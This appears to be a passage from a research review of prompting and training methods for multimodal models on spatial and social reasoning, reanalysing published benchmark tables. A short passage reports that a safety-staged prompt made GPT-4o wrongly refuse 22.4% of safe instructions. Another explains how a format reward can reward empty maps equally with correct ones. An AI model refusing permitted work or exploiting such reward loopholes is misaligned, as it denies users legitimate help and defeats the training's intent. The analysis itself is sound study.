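| Sphinx | 71.6 / 70.3 / 74.2 | 16.3 / 21.5 / 22.5 | 50.0 / 60.4 / 61.9 |
| GPT-4V | 69.1 / 72.5 / 74.0 | 33.5 / 41.0 / 43.3 | 64.8 / 65.5 / 67.8 |

Prompting with a scene graph beat the plain prompt in every comparison, but some of the gain comes from writing anything before the answer. On Winoground, GPT-4V gained 9.8 points with the scene graph and 7.5 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

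The Winoground scores also depend on a second model. In the tests that involve two images, the model wrote its reasoning about each image and caption, and GPT-4 then picked out the intended answer, according to the supplement to the conference version, *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2024). More detailed text may simply have made that answer easier for GPT-4 to identify. The supplement also reports slight losses of 0.8 points on GQA and 0.6 on VL-Checklist, and attributes them to the models' heavy training on the images those benchmarks use.

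Gains of a few points are hard to interpret because multimodal models are sensitive to wording. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 types of prompt on ten models and found that phrasing and structure alone could shift accuracy by up to 15%. On one benchmark, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt and averaged 57.8% across all the prompts, excluding the best and worst tenth. A new prompt can therefore beat a plain baseline by four points just because it is phrased or structured differently.

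### Captions, random graphs and graphs without JSON

Mitra and colleagues ran more controls than is usual in papers on structured prompts. They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on seven types of SEED-Bench question. Several of their reported averages don't match their scores for the seven types, so the last column gives the simple mean of those scores.

| What the model has when it answers | Reported weighted average | Simple mean |
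|---|---|---|
| Image only | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| Image and JSON scene graph | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Image and scene graph, JSON not required | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| Image and caption | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| Image and JSON "description" | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| Image and random scene graph | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| JSON scene graph, image removed | 46.0 | 47.1 |

The paper concludes that JSON helps and reports a loss of 2.0 points without it. Its table implies an overall loss of 4.0 points, which is impossible because no question type lost more than 2.5. The simple mean across question types fell by 1.3 points without the JSON requirement, but was still slightly higher than with no graph.

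A caption did about as well as a scene graph without JSON formatting. On spatial relations, it scored 55.3 to the JSON graph's 54.5, although explicit relations are supposed to be the graph's main advantage. Asking for a caption doesn't guarantee that the model mentions the same facts it would put in a graph, although the paper describes the two as having the same informational context.

The "description" row complicates the claim about JSON. The researchers only replaced "scene graph" with "description" in the prompt, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. This change had at least as large an effect as removing JSON. The researchers suggest that the term "scene graph" helps the model use what it learned about scene graphs in training.

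The random graph is the best control for content because it is structured text about something unrelated. The model did slightly worse with it than with no graph, so neither the format nor the additional text was enough to produce the gain. The control is not quite neutral, though, because an irrelevant graph can also distract the model.

Graph length seems to matter little. Graphs of 256 tokens scored best, and those of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens scored within 0.6 points of them. Leaving out any one of objects, attributes or relationships lowered the reported average by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Together, these controls suggest that relevant content produced most of the gain in this one model, and that the JSON format added perhaps a point.

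The evidence on other models is less reliable. Mitra and colleagues report no benefit for the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B and conclude that the method suits larger models. But their detailed scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B are identical to those the supplement gives for InstructBLIP-13B, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

### Captions and scene graphs on other models

*Visual Thoughts* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing prose against JSON directly. Four models were given the same images and questions. Each model first wrote either a caption or a JSON scene graph, then reasoned step by step from it. The scene-graph prompt was almost identical to the one used by Mitra and colleagues. The scores are averages over nine sets of questions.

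| Model | Neither | Caption first | JSON scene graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.4 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6 | 56.6 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 56.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

The caption and the graph scored within one point of each other for every model, and each did better on two models. The graphs averaged 364 tokens and the captions 139, so the extra 225 tokens did not consistently improve accuracy.

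The gains over the baseline in the first column seem overstated. The baseline prompt told the models to avoid visual descriptions while reasoning, and they might otherwise have used them. The baseline also used one call, while the other conditions used two.

Cheng and colleagues argue that graphs are better than captions for relations between objects, citing a set of questions about relative position. The percentages fit a set of 76 questions. If that is the size, GPT-4o got four more questions right with the graph, and Qwen2-VL got five more. LLaVA's score was the same either way. GPT-4o-mini's caption scores for position and attributes appear to be swapped. If so, it got seven fewer position questions right with the graph, and the evidence that graphs are better for relations is very weak.

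The two prompts also request different content, since one asks for a comprehensive caption suited to the question and the other asks for relevant objects, attributes and relationships. The results show that a question-specific caption is a good substitute for a JSON scene graph, but they don't separate the effect of the JSON format from the effect of the content.

### Perception, situation and norm

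*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) prescribes stages of reasoning for social questions but leaves their form mostly open. The model writes three labelled sections before its answer. It starts with "perception", where it may report only what is visible, such as posture and objects. It then works out what is going on under "situation", using only the first section. Finally, it judges which answer best fits social conventions under "norm".

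The main test is VAGUE, a set of 1,677 ambiguous remarks with images. In one example, a speaker asks a man who is busy drinking whether he is trying to set a record for not speaking. The model has to recognise that the speaker wants him to join the conversation. The researchers compared the three stages with a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning and the scene-graph method. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the twelve models they tested.

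| Model | Direct | Step by step | Scene graph | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 58.3 | 46.7 | 67.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 47.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 73.1 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.5 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 44.4 |
| Idefics3-8B | 51.0 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 48.2 |

Answering in three stages was more accurate than answering directly for eleven of the twelve models, while the scene graph lowered accuracy for all twelve, by 3.7 to 13.1 points. Park, Deng and colleagues argue that a list of objects doesn't help a model work out what a speaker means. Their explanation is plausible, and it limits the earlier claim that scene graphs help with images in general. A graph may also distract the model from the remark by filling the context with unrelated objects.

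On MoMentS, which asks what people in short videos believe or intend, the benefit is much smaller. The paper claims an average gain of 4.6 points, but the nine models in its main table gain an average of only 0.9 points over a direct answer. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 7.8 points. The scene graph did less harm than on VAGUE, and Gemini 3.0 Flash gained 3.7 points with it.

On social questions from a third benchmark, M³CoT, the three stages raised GPT-4o's score from 57.2% to 69.2% but barely changed the scores of GPT-5.2 (80.0% to 80.5%) and o1 (81.4% to 81.5%). GPT-5.2 and o1 already reason before they answer, so prescribed stages may add little. Asking GPT-5.2 to think step by step lowered its score to 68.3%. Answers that the scorer failed to extract might explain part of this surprisingly large drop.

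The gain could come from the stages, the extra text or the hints in the prompt. An experiment that added the stages one at a time partly separates these possible causes. GPT-4o scored as follows.

| Stages in the prompt | VAGUE | MoMentS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 70.7% |
| Perception | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Perception, situation | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Perception, situation, norm | 67.4% | 72.3% |

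On VAGUE, each added stage also adds text, so either could explain the steady rise in accuracy. On MoMentS, the first two stages lowered accuracy and the third raised it above that of a direct answer, which would be unexpected if only output length mattered. But MoMentS has only 325 questions, so the final gain is about five questions.

The third stage also gives the model advice about the task. In the VAGUE prompt, it tells the model to consider whether the remark is literal, sarcastic or indirect, which is most of what makes the task difficult. A control would add that instruction to an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Without that control, the advice alone could explain the gain.

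The safety test has a similar problem. It used VLGuard, a set of images paired with instructions, to measure how often GPT-4o complied with an unsafe instruction about a safe image. The rate was 28.3% with step-by-step reasoning, 46.4% with a scene graph and 14.9% with the three stages. Adding a moral clause to the step-by-step prompt lowered the rate to 19.0%, so the clause alone gave much of the improvement. The staged prompt also told the model to refuse unsafe instructions, and with this prompt the model wrongly refused 22.4% of safe ones.

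### Causal questions with a word limit

An output limit, by contrast, reduces how much a model can write. *CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 14 models on 800 causal questions about 100 photographs, then changed each question in four ways. One change, "minimalist output", limits the output to a few words with no punctuation.

A judge model, GPT-5.1, marks three things in each answer as right or wrong: the relevant objects (r₁), the physical mechanism (r₂) and the causal conclusion (r₃). The score, called Deep Causal Reasoning or DCR, gives credit for a later part only if the earlier parts are right:

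$$\mathrm{DCR}=\frac{r_1+r_1r_2+r_1r_2r_3}{3}$$

An answer scores 2/3 if it names the right objects and mechanism but draws the wrong conclusion, and 0 if it does not name the right objects, even if its conclusion is right. Gao and colleagues report the average score over all questions as a percentage. They also calculate an effective score, which counts any answer that breaks the limit as zero.

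| Model | No limit | Minimalist output | Minimalist output, violations count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.7 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 48.5 | 42.4 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.5 lost 23.6 points and Llama lost only 6.1, but nearly all of Llama's credit came from answers that broke the rules, so it didn't handle the limit better. MiniMax got no credit from compliant answers, and its score fell by almost 30 points even when violations were allowed. A single full stop counts as a violation, so these models may have written short answers that failed only on punctuation.

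GPT-5.5's loss does not show a loss of causal understanding. In one example, a man in a photograph catches a frisbee, and the original question asks which of his actions affects it. The limited version instructs the model to describe his action in four words or fewer. The benchmark's answer is "man catches holds frisbee". Those four words have to convey the objects, the mechanism and the conclusion, so a model that omits one of them loses credit even if it understood the scene perfectly.

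The general instructions change too. Without a limit, the model is asked for the relevant objects, the physical action or contact, and the outcome, almost exactly the three things the judge checks for. With a limit, it is told only to obey the constraint and base its answer on the image. The comparison therefore changes the question's wording, the requested content and the available space, as well as the format. For models that don't reason separately before answering, the limit also removes any written working.

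In a further test, Gao and colleagues gave five models the reference answer and its rationale along with the image and the limited question. GPT-5.5's score rose from 65.7 to 83.2, and the average rose from 59.6 to 79.6. The models seem to have had trouble choosing what to put in the few words allowed, since supplying the answer would not have helped so much if the limit had simply left too little space for a creditable one. But the supplied text also shows what the judge gives credit for, and answers didn't have to obey the word limit in this scoring, so the test doesn't isolate reasoning.

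The judge is another source of uncertainty. In an audit of 280 answers, people gave higher scores than GPT-5.1 did: 90.5 versus 72.0 for answers without a limit, and 63.7 versus 49.4 for minimalist ones. People still scored the minimalist answers about 27 points lower, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the automatic judge.

The other three changes alter the task, so they can't measure the effect of format. The first replaces object names with labels such as "Node_A", and the model has to work out what each label refers to. The second requires the model to give a coordinate on the relevant object before the explanation, and average scores fell from about 77 to 41.9. InternVL3-38B scored 32.0 in this condition and only 33.8 after receiving the reference answer, so a missing causal explanation was very unlikely to be its main problem. The third adds a false claim about the image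 and asks the model to check it. All 14 models scored higher, with an average of 90.2, but the question and marking criteria had also changed to include rejecting the claim.

### The same facts in prose and in JSON

*Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) provides good evidence that the content of a description can help without an elaborate format. Its questions ask whether two objects in an image share a property such as colour or material. The method has the model describe each object separately, then uses the descriptions to correct the model's direct answer. On reworded versions of the questions, this raised average accuracy across eight models from 64.8% to 79.9%. In 71.6% of the wrong answers that the method corrected, both descriptions matched the dataset's annotations exactly, so the models could often describe both objects correctly and still get the comparison wrong.

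*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) separates the effect of an instruction from the effect of the text it produces. The researchers measured how much accuracy models lost when cut off from the image. Asking for a chain of thought produced a loss that disappeared when the model had to answer immediately under the same instruction, so the wording of the instruction didn't cause it. The researchers note that they can't say whether the content of the reasoning mattered or only its length, because the response formats also differed in length.

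Other comparisons of prose and JSON concern different parts of the task. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models invented languages for describing images to each other. Plain-text languages worked better than JSON ones, but they were also richer, so the comparison changed content as well as format. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a test on inconsistencies in scientific papers, changes the format of the answer options that the model reads. With prose options, models could score well without seeing the relevant part of the paper, and JSON options reduced this effect. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) has JSON and plain-text prompts for questions about charts, but its JSON prompt allows only the final answer and forbids a rationale.

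No published experiment seems to have tested one multimodal model on the same images and requested the same content before the answer, once in free text and once in JSON. Fan's matched prose control comes close, but it uses text-only maths problems.

Such an experiment would need two parts. The first would test how the model reads each format. A program would write out one list of facts about each image both as JSON and as ordinary sentences. For the room, the sentence version would be "There is a chair, a table and a lamp. The lamp is lit. The table is to the right of the chair." The model would answer from the image and one of the two versions. Since the facts are identical, any consistent difference in accuracy would come from the format or from the number of tokens it uses. Adding neutral text to the shorter version would help separate these two effects.

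The second part would have the model write the content itself. Both prompts would name the same objects, attributes and relationships in the same order, with the same generous token limit and final question. The researcher would then check which facts each output contains, because a model may write less in JSON even when asked for the same content. A direct answer and a scene graph from an unrelated image would serve as controls. Each condition would need several wordings and repeated runs because the effects of prompts vary so much. The researcher would also need to count correct answers even when the JSON didn't parse.

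## Training models to write maps and tagged reasoning

Frozen models often follow a map format well but fill it with wrong positions. Training can improve the format, the map's content or the model's use of the map, and it may improve one without the others.

### Imitation and reward

*Supervised fine-tuning* uses worked examples. Each one contains the images, the question and the complete output that the model should write. With visual tokens V, question tokens T and target output y₁ to y_L, training adjusts the model to reduce

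$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(y_j \mid V,\,T,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to every token of the example. A map coordinate counts the same as a bracket. If the chair belongs in column 2, the loss for that token depends only on the probability of "2", so a guess of 3 scores no better than a guess of 9.

*Reinforcement learning* doesn't need worked outputs. The model writes several outputs for the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the work below uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against the others in its group. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy*, give the formula. An output with reward Rᵢ has the advantage

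$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much each update can change the model.

### A reward for an empty map

In their MindCube experiments, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a structurally valid output and 5 for a correct answer. Suppose a model writes four outputs for the chair question, where the correct answer is "table", and the checker accepts any valid JSON list of objects.

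| Map | Answer | Format reward | Answer reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | table | 1 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Empty list | table | 1 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Correct | lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All objects on one square | lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The four outputs' rewards have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Training therefore reinforces the empty map as strongly as the correct one, and discourages a correct map with a wrong answer as strongly as a useless map. A stricter checker would reject the empty map but still accept one that puts three objects on the same square. The format reward affects the advantages only when some outputs in a group break the format. All four outputs earned it here, so subtracting the mean removes it.

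Accurate maps can still lead to a higher average reward if they help the model answer correctly. The expected reward for a valid output is 1 + 5 × P(right answer | map). If the model is right 60% of the time after a correct map and 50% after a wrong one, a correct map raises the expected reward by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the model ignores its map, the difference is zero, and the reward does not improve the map.

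Wang and colleagues also tested the rewards separately. Accuracy was 40.57% before training, 45.05% with a format reward alone, 50.76% with an answer reward alone and 49.52% with both. The last two differ by only 13 questions out of 1,050, so adding the format reward to the answer reward made no clear difference. The format reward alone raised accuracy by 4.5 points, possibly because more outputs contained an answer that the scorer could read.

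### What MindCube's models learned

For fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues built 10,000 reasoning chains and ground-truth maps by filling templates with the dataset's annotations. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which they had earlier tested with frozen weights, and tested it on the same 1,050 questions. As before, only the augmented maps include the cameras.

| Training | Model writes | Accuracy | Isomorphic rate |
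|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 37.81% | |
| Fine-tuning | Answer | 52.67% | |
| Fine-tuning | Reasoning, answer | 55.43% | |
| Fine-tuning | Plain map, answer | 54.29% | 45.52% |
| Fine-tuning | Augmented map, answer | 52.48% | 13.90% |
| Fine-tuning | Plain map, reasoning, answer | 57.81% | 35.33% |
| Fine-tuning | Augmented map, reasoning, answer | 54.29% | 15.33% |
| Reinforcement only | Reasoning, answer | 49.52% | |
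| Reinforcement only | Plain map, reasoning, answer | 50.86% | 6.67% |
| Reinforcement only | Augmented map, reasoning, answer | 52.48% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | Reasoning, answer | 59.14% | |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | Plain map, reasoning, answer | 61.33% | 35.33% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | Augmented map, reasoning, answer | 60.86% | 16.95% |

Most of the improvement came from training on answers alone, which produced 156 more right answers than the frozen model. Training on a plain map followed by reasoning added 54 more, and reinforcement learning another 37. Reasoning without a map accounts for 29 of those 54. Compared with reasoning alone, the plain map therefore added 25 right answers after fine-tuning and 23 after reinforcement learning. The map helped in both cases, but the gains are modest. When Wang and colleagues changed only the learning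 rate, batch size or warm-up of the answer-only model, its accuracy varied between 50.67% and 52.67%.

The gains are also concentrated in one type of question. Compared with the answer-only model, the model that wrote a map and then reasoned correctly answered 52 more "among" questions, 4 more "rotation" questions and 2 fewer of the third type. Reinforcement learning added another 48 correct answers on "among" questions but reduced the number on "rotation" questions by 14, leaving the best model at 29.5% on rotation, below the 36% expected from guessing.

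The original questions use words such as "left" and "back" to indicate where each photograph was taken. Wang and colleagues removed these words and fine-tuned again. The best score at any point in training was 54.0% for the map with reasoning and 52.8% for answers alone, a lead of about 13 questions instead of 54. Some of the original lead may therefore have come from reasoning about the directional words, which reduced the need to match the photographs to one another.

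A separate test also suggests that the improvement comes from the language side of the model. Training only the vision encoder left accuracy unchanged at 37.81%, while training only the language model raised it to 51.43%.

### Better maps without better answers

The model that wrote only a plain map before its answer produced 478 fully correct maps. The model that also wrote out its reasoning produced 371 but answered 37 more questions correctly.

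The gap is wider when the training maps list their objects in a fixed order, such as clockwise from the camera. The map-only model's isomorphic rate rose from 45.52% to 89.05%, but its accuracy rose only from 54.29% to 54.38%, a gain of one right answer. It produced 935 correct maps and 571 right answers, so at least 364 of the correct maps came with a wrong answer. A fixed order probably makes the map easier to write because the coordinates can follow much the same sequence every time, leaving the model to fill in the names. For this reason, Wang and colleagues use a random order for their main results.

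The model trained to write augmented maps using only reinforcement learning answered 551 questions correctly without producing a single correct map. In one sample output, it listed only one object, the white jar at the centre of the scene, and placed the jar and all four cameras at [265, 436], which is outside the 10×10 grid.

Wang and colleagues also show what several models wrote when asked what is to the left of this jar from the fourth viewpoint. The fine-tuned model with augmented maps and reasoning wrote a map that puts a bed sheet there, but its reasoning then assigned the objects to different photographs and led to "table". After reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning used an arrangement that agrees with the earlier map, and it answered "bed sheet". One question can't show how common this is, but it fits the overall figures. Reinforcement learning raised the plain-map model's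 accuracy by 3.5 points but left its isomorphic rate at 35.33%, so the gain probably didn't come from better maps.

The paper's explanation is that training on both tasks forces the model to build a map it can use, even if the map is less exact. The random-order results don't establish this, since the reasoning templates alone produce much of the gain. The fixed-order results are better evidence. Training on maps and reasoning scored 60.76%, compared with 53.52% for reasoning alone, a difference of 76 questions. Reinforcement learning raised the map model's score to 70.67%. Learning to write the map seems to have helped under those conditions.

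### Tags for each stage of reasoning

*LLaVA-CoT* (2024) introduced a staged form of tagged reasoning for multimodal models. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to write four tagged sections: a summary of how to approach the question, a caption of the relevant parts of the image, the reasoning, and a conclusion. The user sees only the conclusion. GPT-4o wrote the staged answers for the roughly 100,000 training examples.

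The published version, *LLaVA-CoT* (2025), compares the full method with training on the original short answers and with training on the staged answers without the tags. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6 |
| Original questions and answers | 59.0 |
| Staged answers without tags | 60.9 |
| Staged answers with tags | 62.4 |

The paper calls the tags essential, but they account for only 1.5 of the 5.8 points gained. With tags, scores were 0.7 to 3.3 points higher on five of the benchmarks and 0.4 points lower on the sixth. The content of the reasoning mattered more than the tags on one benchmark's maths questions, where the score rose from 51.6 with short answers to 64.4 with staged answers without tags, and was 64.0 when tags were added.

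According to the caption of the results table, the tagged model also used a search procedure at test time, which would make the comparison unfair. Another table lists the same 62.4 for the model without the search, so the caption is probably wrong.

The tags are also used in that search. They mark where each stage ends, so software can sample several versions of a stage, have a separate model score them, and go back to the previous stage if none is good enough. The search raised the average from 62.4 to 65.5, about twice the effect of the tags in training, but it required generating much more text.

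### Calculating from a map

MindCube's map-only models had to get from coordinates to an answer in one step. *Map2Thought* trains a 7-billion-parameter video model to write out the calculation that leads from the map to the answer. Vision software builds the map instead of the model. The map records each object's position on a 20×20 grid, and its position and size in metres.

In one example, the question asks for the distance between a backpack and a table. The model copies the centre c and half-size s of each object from the map and calculates the gap between them along each axis:

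$$\max\bigl(0,\;|c_1-c_2|-(s_1+s_2)\bigr)$$

The centres are 1.89, 3.04 and 0.27 metres apart along the three axes, and the half-sizes add up to 1.40, 3.05 and 0.73. The gap is therefore 0.49 metres along one axis and zero along the other two. The model then writes that it will estimate the final distance from this figure and the video, and answers 0.7, so the written calculation doesn't determine the answer.

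The ablation used a quarter of the training data and VSI-Bench, the benchmark of questions about indoor videos.

| Map | Written calculation | All questions | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 54.0% | 47.4% |
| Built by software | No | 54.0% | 45.9% |
| Built by software | Yes | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Coarse grid | No | 49.7% | 46.4% |
| Ground truth | Yes | 73.7% | 86.1% |

The map did not help this model until the model also learned to calculate from it, which agrees with MindCube's results. The coarse grid reduced accuracy most on distances in metres, from 41.7% to 19.4%.

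The advantage shrinks as training data increases. With a tenth of the data, the map and calculation added 5.4 points over the baseline. With all of it, the overall scores were nearly equal, at 61.0% and 60.9%, but the baseline scored 80.5% on relative direction, compared with 69.8% for the model using the map and calculation. *Map2Thought* attributes its lower direction score to errors in the software's maps. Given enough examples, the baseline evidently learned to judge direction more accurately from the video than was possible with those maps.

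### Rewarding an accurate map

*OmniView-Space* (2026) changes the reward so that an empty map no longer earns as much as a good one. It trains Qwen3-VL-4B to write a JSON map from the viewpoint that the question asks about. A program draws the map as an image, and the model reasons from the drawing. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{ans}}+\lambda R_{\text{fmt}}+\mathbf{1}[\text{answer right}]\,\bigl(\alpha R_{\text{object}}+\beta R_{\text{cam}}\bigr)$$

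The object term matches the objects in the map to those in a reference map and compares their positions and sizes. The camera term does the same for the cameras' positions and directions. In the chair example, a correct map with the answer "table" now gets a higher reward than an empty map with the same answer. A correct map with the wrong answer, "lamp", still gets no extra reward. The reference maps come from software that reconstructs the scene, and any errors in them become part of the target.

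With the map reward, the model scored 65.7% on MindCube's 1,050 questions, compared with 63.6% without it. On another test of questions about several images, it scored 31.6% with the reward and 29.1% without it. Map accuracy rose from 39.4% to 52.9% during training with the reward, and more slowly without it. The reward improved the maps, but its effect on answers is less certain. The two models' accuracy already differed by 5 points at the start of their training curves, so a final difference of 2 points could easily have another cause.

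Much of the MindCube score may also be specific to that benchmark, which supplied 10,000 of the training examples. *OmniView-Space* reports a similar problem for Wang and colleagues' 3B model, which scored 23.9% and 20.8% on two other spatial benchmarks, while a 7B model from the same family without the map training scored 27.1% and 33.8%. The size difference explains some of the gap, but there is little sign that learning to write MindCube maps gave the model a general spatial skill.

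### Longer reasoning and the image

Tian and colleagues examined whether reasoning can go on too long. They interrupted three multimodal models trained to reason at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks with many perceptual questions, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

They then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. GPT-5 attributed 55.23% to misreading the image and 33.05% to faulty logic. Many of the misreadings were "recoverable", meaning that Vision-R1 had given the right answer at some earlier interruption. They acknowledge that this criterion is generous. A model making ten independent random guesses among four options would hit the right answer at least once 94% of the time. Successive answers from one chain of thought aren't independent, so the real figure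 for chance would be lower, but some errors must count as recoverable only because of a lucky guess.

The proposed cause is "visual forgetting". As the chain of thought grew, the share of the model's attention on visual tokens fell almost to nothing. Attention weights control how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation, but they are only a rough guide to what the model uses. To test the idea, Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, or added a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both changes reduced the late decline, and showing the image again raised final accuracy by around 1.5%.

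Their remedy in training is another reward. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each image without seeing the question. During training, software cuts the model's reasoning at 20 random points and asks the model to judge one claim at each. If sₖ is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 otherwise, aₖ is the position of the cut and T the length of the reasoning, then

$$R_{\text{perc}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

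A claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because the model tends to lose track of the image towards the end. As in *OmniView-Space*, an output earns this reward only when its final answer is right. Otherwise the model could raise its score by hardly reasoning at all. The resulting 7B model averaged 51.1% on six maths benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. Because the two models' training differed in other ways, this comparison is weaker evidence for the reward than the rise in accuracy when Tian and colleagues increased the number of claims from zero.

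A later study, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026), disputes that forgetting is the cause, at least for short reasoning. Zhang tested eight open models on two-option spatial questions with at most 512 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning lowered accuracy significantly in six of them, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Showing the image again recovered at most 0.8 points. Neutral filler text of the same length, placed in a separate turn, left accuracy within 2.3 points of a direct answer, so length wasn't the cause either.

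The losses came mostly from what the models wrote. Zhang collected 3,014 cases in which the direct answer was right and the reasoned answer was wrong, all on questions about which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In 57% of them the model wrote a false spatial relation, and in another 24% it wrote a true one and then chose the wrong option. The two studies can both be right, since a model may lose track of the image over thousands of tokens and may also make a mistake in the first sentence. But they suggest different training. If a false sentence causes the wrong answer, the model needs to learn to check the image again before it answers. In a pilot with one model, Zhang fine-tuned on fixed reasoning texts paired with answers that depended on the image, and this restored the checking on natural photographs.

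Reasoning did not lower the accuracy of any of the six frontier closed models Zhang tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The problem may therefore be limited to open models, and the largest one tested had 38 billion parameters.

### Training with and without required thinking

Developers can leave written reasoning out of reinforcement learning if it sometimes hurts accuracy. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes the usual method. The prompt forbids thinking, and the model gets a reward of 1 only when its output exactly matches the right answer, with no separate reward for format. The paper uses this method by default, citing earlier evidence that it can beat training with required thinking on classification, especially for smaller models.

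*Perception-R1* (2025) also reports that adding an explicit thinking process in both training and use lowered results on all four of its perception tasks. Its explanation is that such tasks depend on visual patterns that language doesn't help with. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the non-thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL beats the thinking version at tasks including reading documents and locating objects.

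The widest comparison is in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight models that other groups had trained to think, using reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It ran each model twice on 13 spatial benchmarks, once with the model's usual thinking prompt and once with a prompt that didn't ask for thinking.

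| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GThinker | 62.52% | 39.38% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88% | 47.84% |
| ViGoRL | 60.68% | 62.52% |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99% | 62.18% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26% | 62.85% |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86% | 59.60% |
| TreeVGR | 61.11% | 62.60% |
| ThinkLite | 62.61% | 62.74% |

Six of the eight models scored higher without thinking, but by less than 2 points each. GThinker's score collapsed because it produced malformed output when the prompt no longer matched its training. The differences were also small for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored 0.65 points higher without the thinking prompt, and GPT-4o scored 0.50 points higher with it.

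Seven of the eight trained models, using their thinking prompts, scored below the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 62.68% when it answered directly. Vision-R1 scored 9 points above Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the maths benchmarks that Tian and colleagues used, but almost 4 points below it on the spatial benchmarks that Kancheti and colleagues used. Training a model to reason at length seems to help with problems that need many steps, but not with questions that mainly require looking carefully.

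Kancheti and colleagues also replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". The original model chose that option 76.41% of the time when answering directly, but only 43.4% of the time when asked to think first. The trained models ranged from 5.55% to 47.73%. When asked about a cave and some trees, one of them gave coordinates for the cave entrance and said it was below the trees. Rewards for answers and format may encourage such answers, because training questions usually have an answer among the options and a confident guess sometimes gets the full reward.

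None of these comparisons establishes whether requiring a map works better than answering directly under reinforcement learning. MindCube's reinforcement learning runs all included reasoning, so none trained a model to answer directly with the same rewards. Comparing against such a model would separate the improvement due to practice with rewarded answers from the improvement due to the text written before the answer.

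## Whether a written map shows what the model represents

Training can make a model's maps more accurate without improving its answers, so a map's score is not a substitute for measuring answer accuracy. Researchers also treat a map's score against the ground truth as a measure of the model's internal representation of the space.

A written map shows what the model represents only if two conditions hold. The model must have an internal representation of the layout, meaning a pattern in the numbers it computes that encodes the objects' positions and that it uses when it answers. The map prompt must also make the model write out that representation, so that errors in the map come from errors in the representation. The first condition could fail if the model holds separate facts about a room and combines them into a map only when a prompt requires one. The model could also represent the room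 well but write the map badly.

### Near and far objects on VSI-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested whether maps help with distance questions on VSI-Bench, and also measured how accurate the maps were. For each pair of object categories in a room, they compared the distance on Gemini 1.5 Pro's 10×10 map with the distance on the ground-truth map, and counted the model's distance as correct if the two differed by no more than one square.

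The paper gives no chance level for these scores. The last column of the table adds a simple one, calculated for a map that puts every object on a random square. The calculation assumes that there is one object per category and that each room's objects are spread evenly over the grid.

| True distance in squares | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video-72B | LLaVA-Video-7B | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
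| 1.0–2.1 | 64% | 59% | 50% | 16% |
| 2.1–3.3 | 48% | 45% | 43% | 25% |
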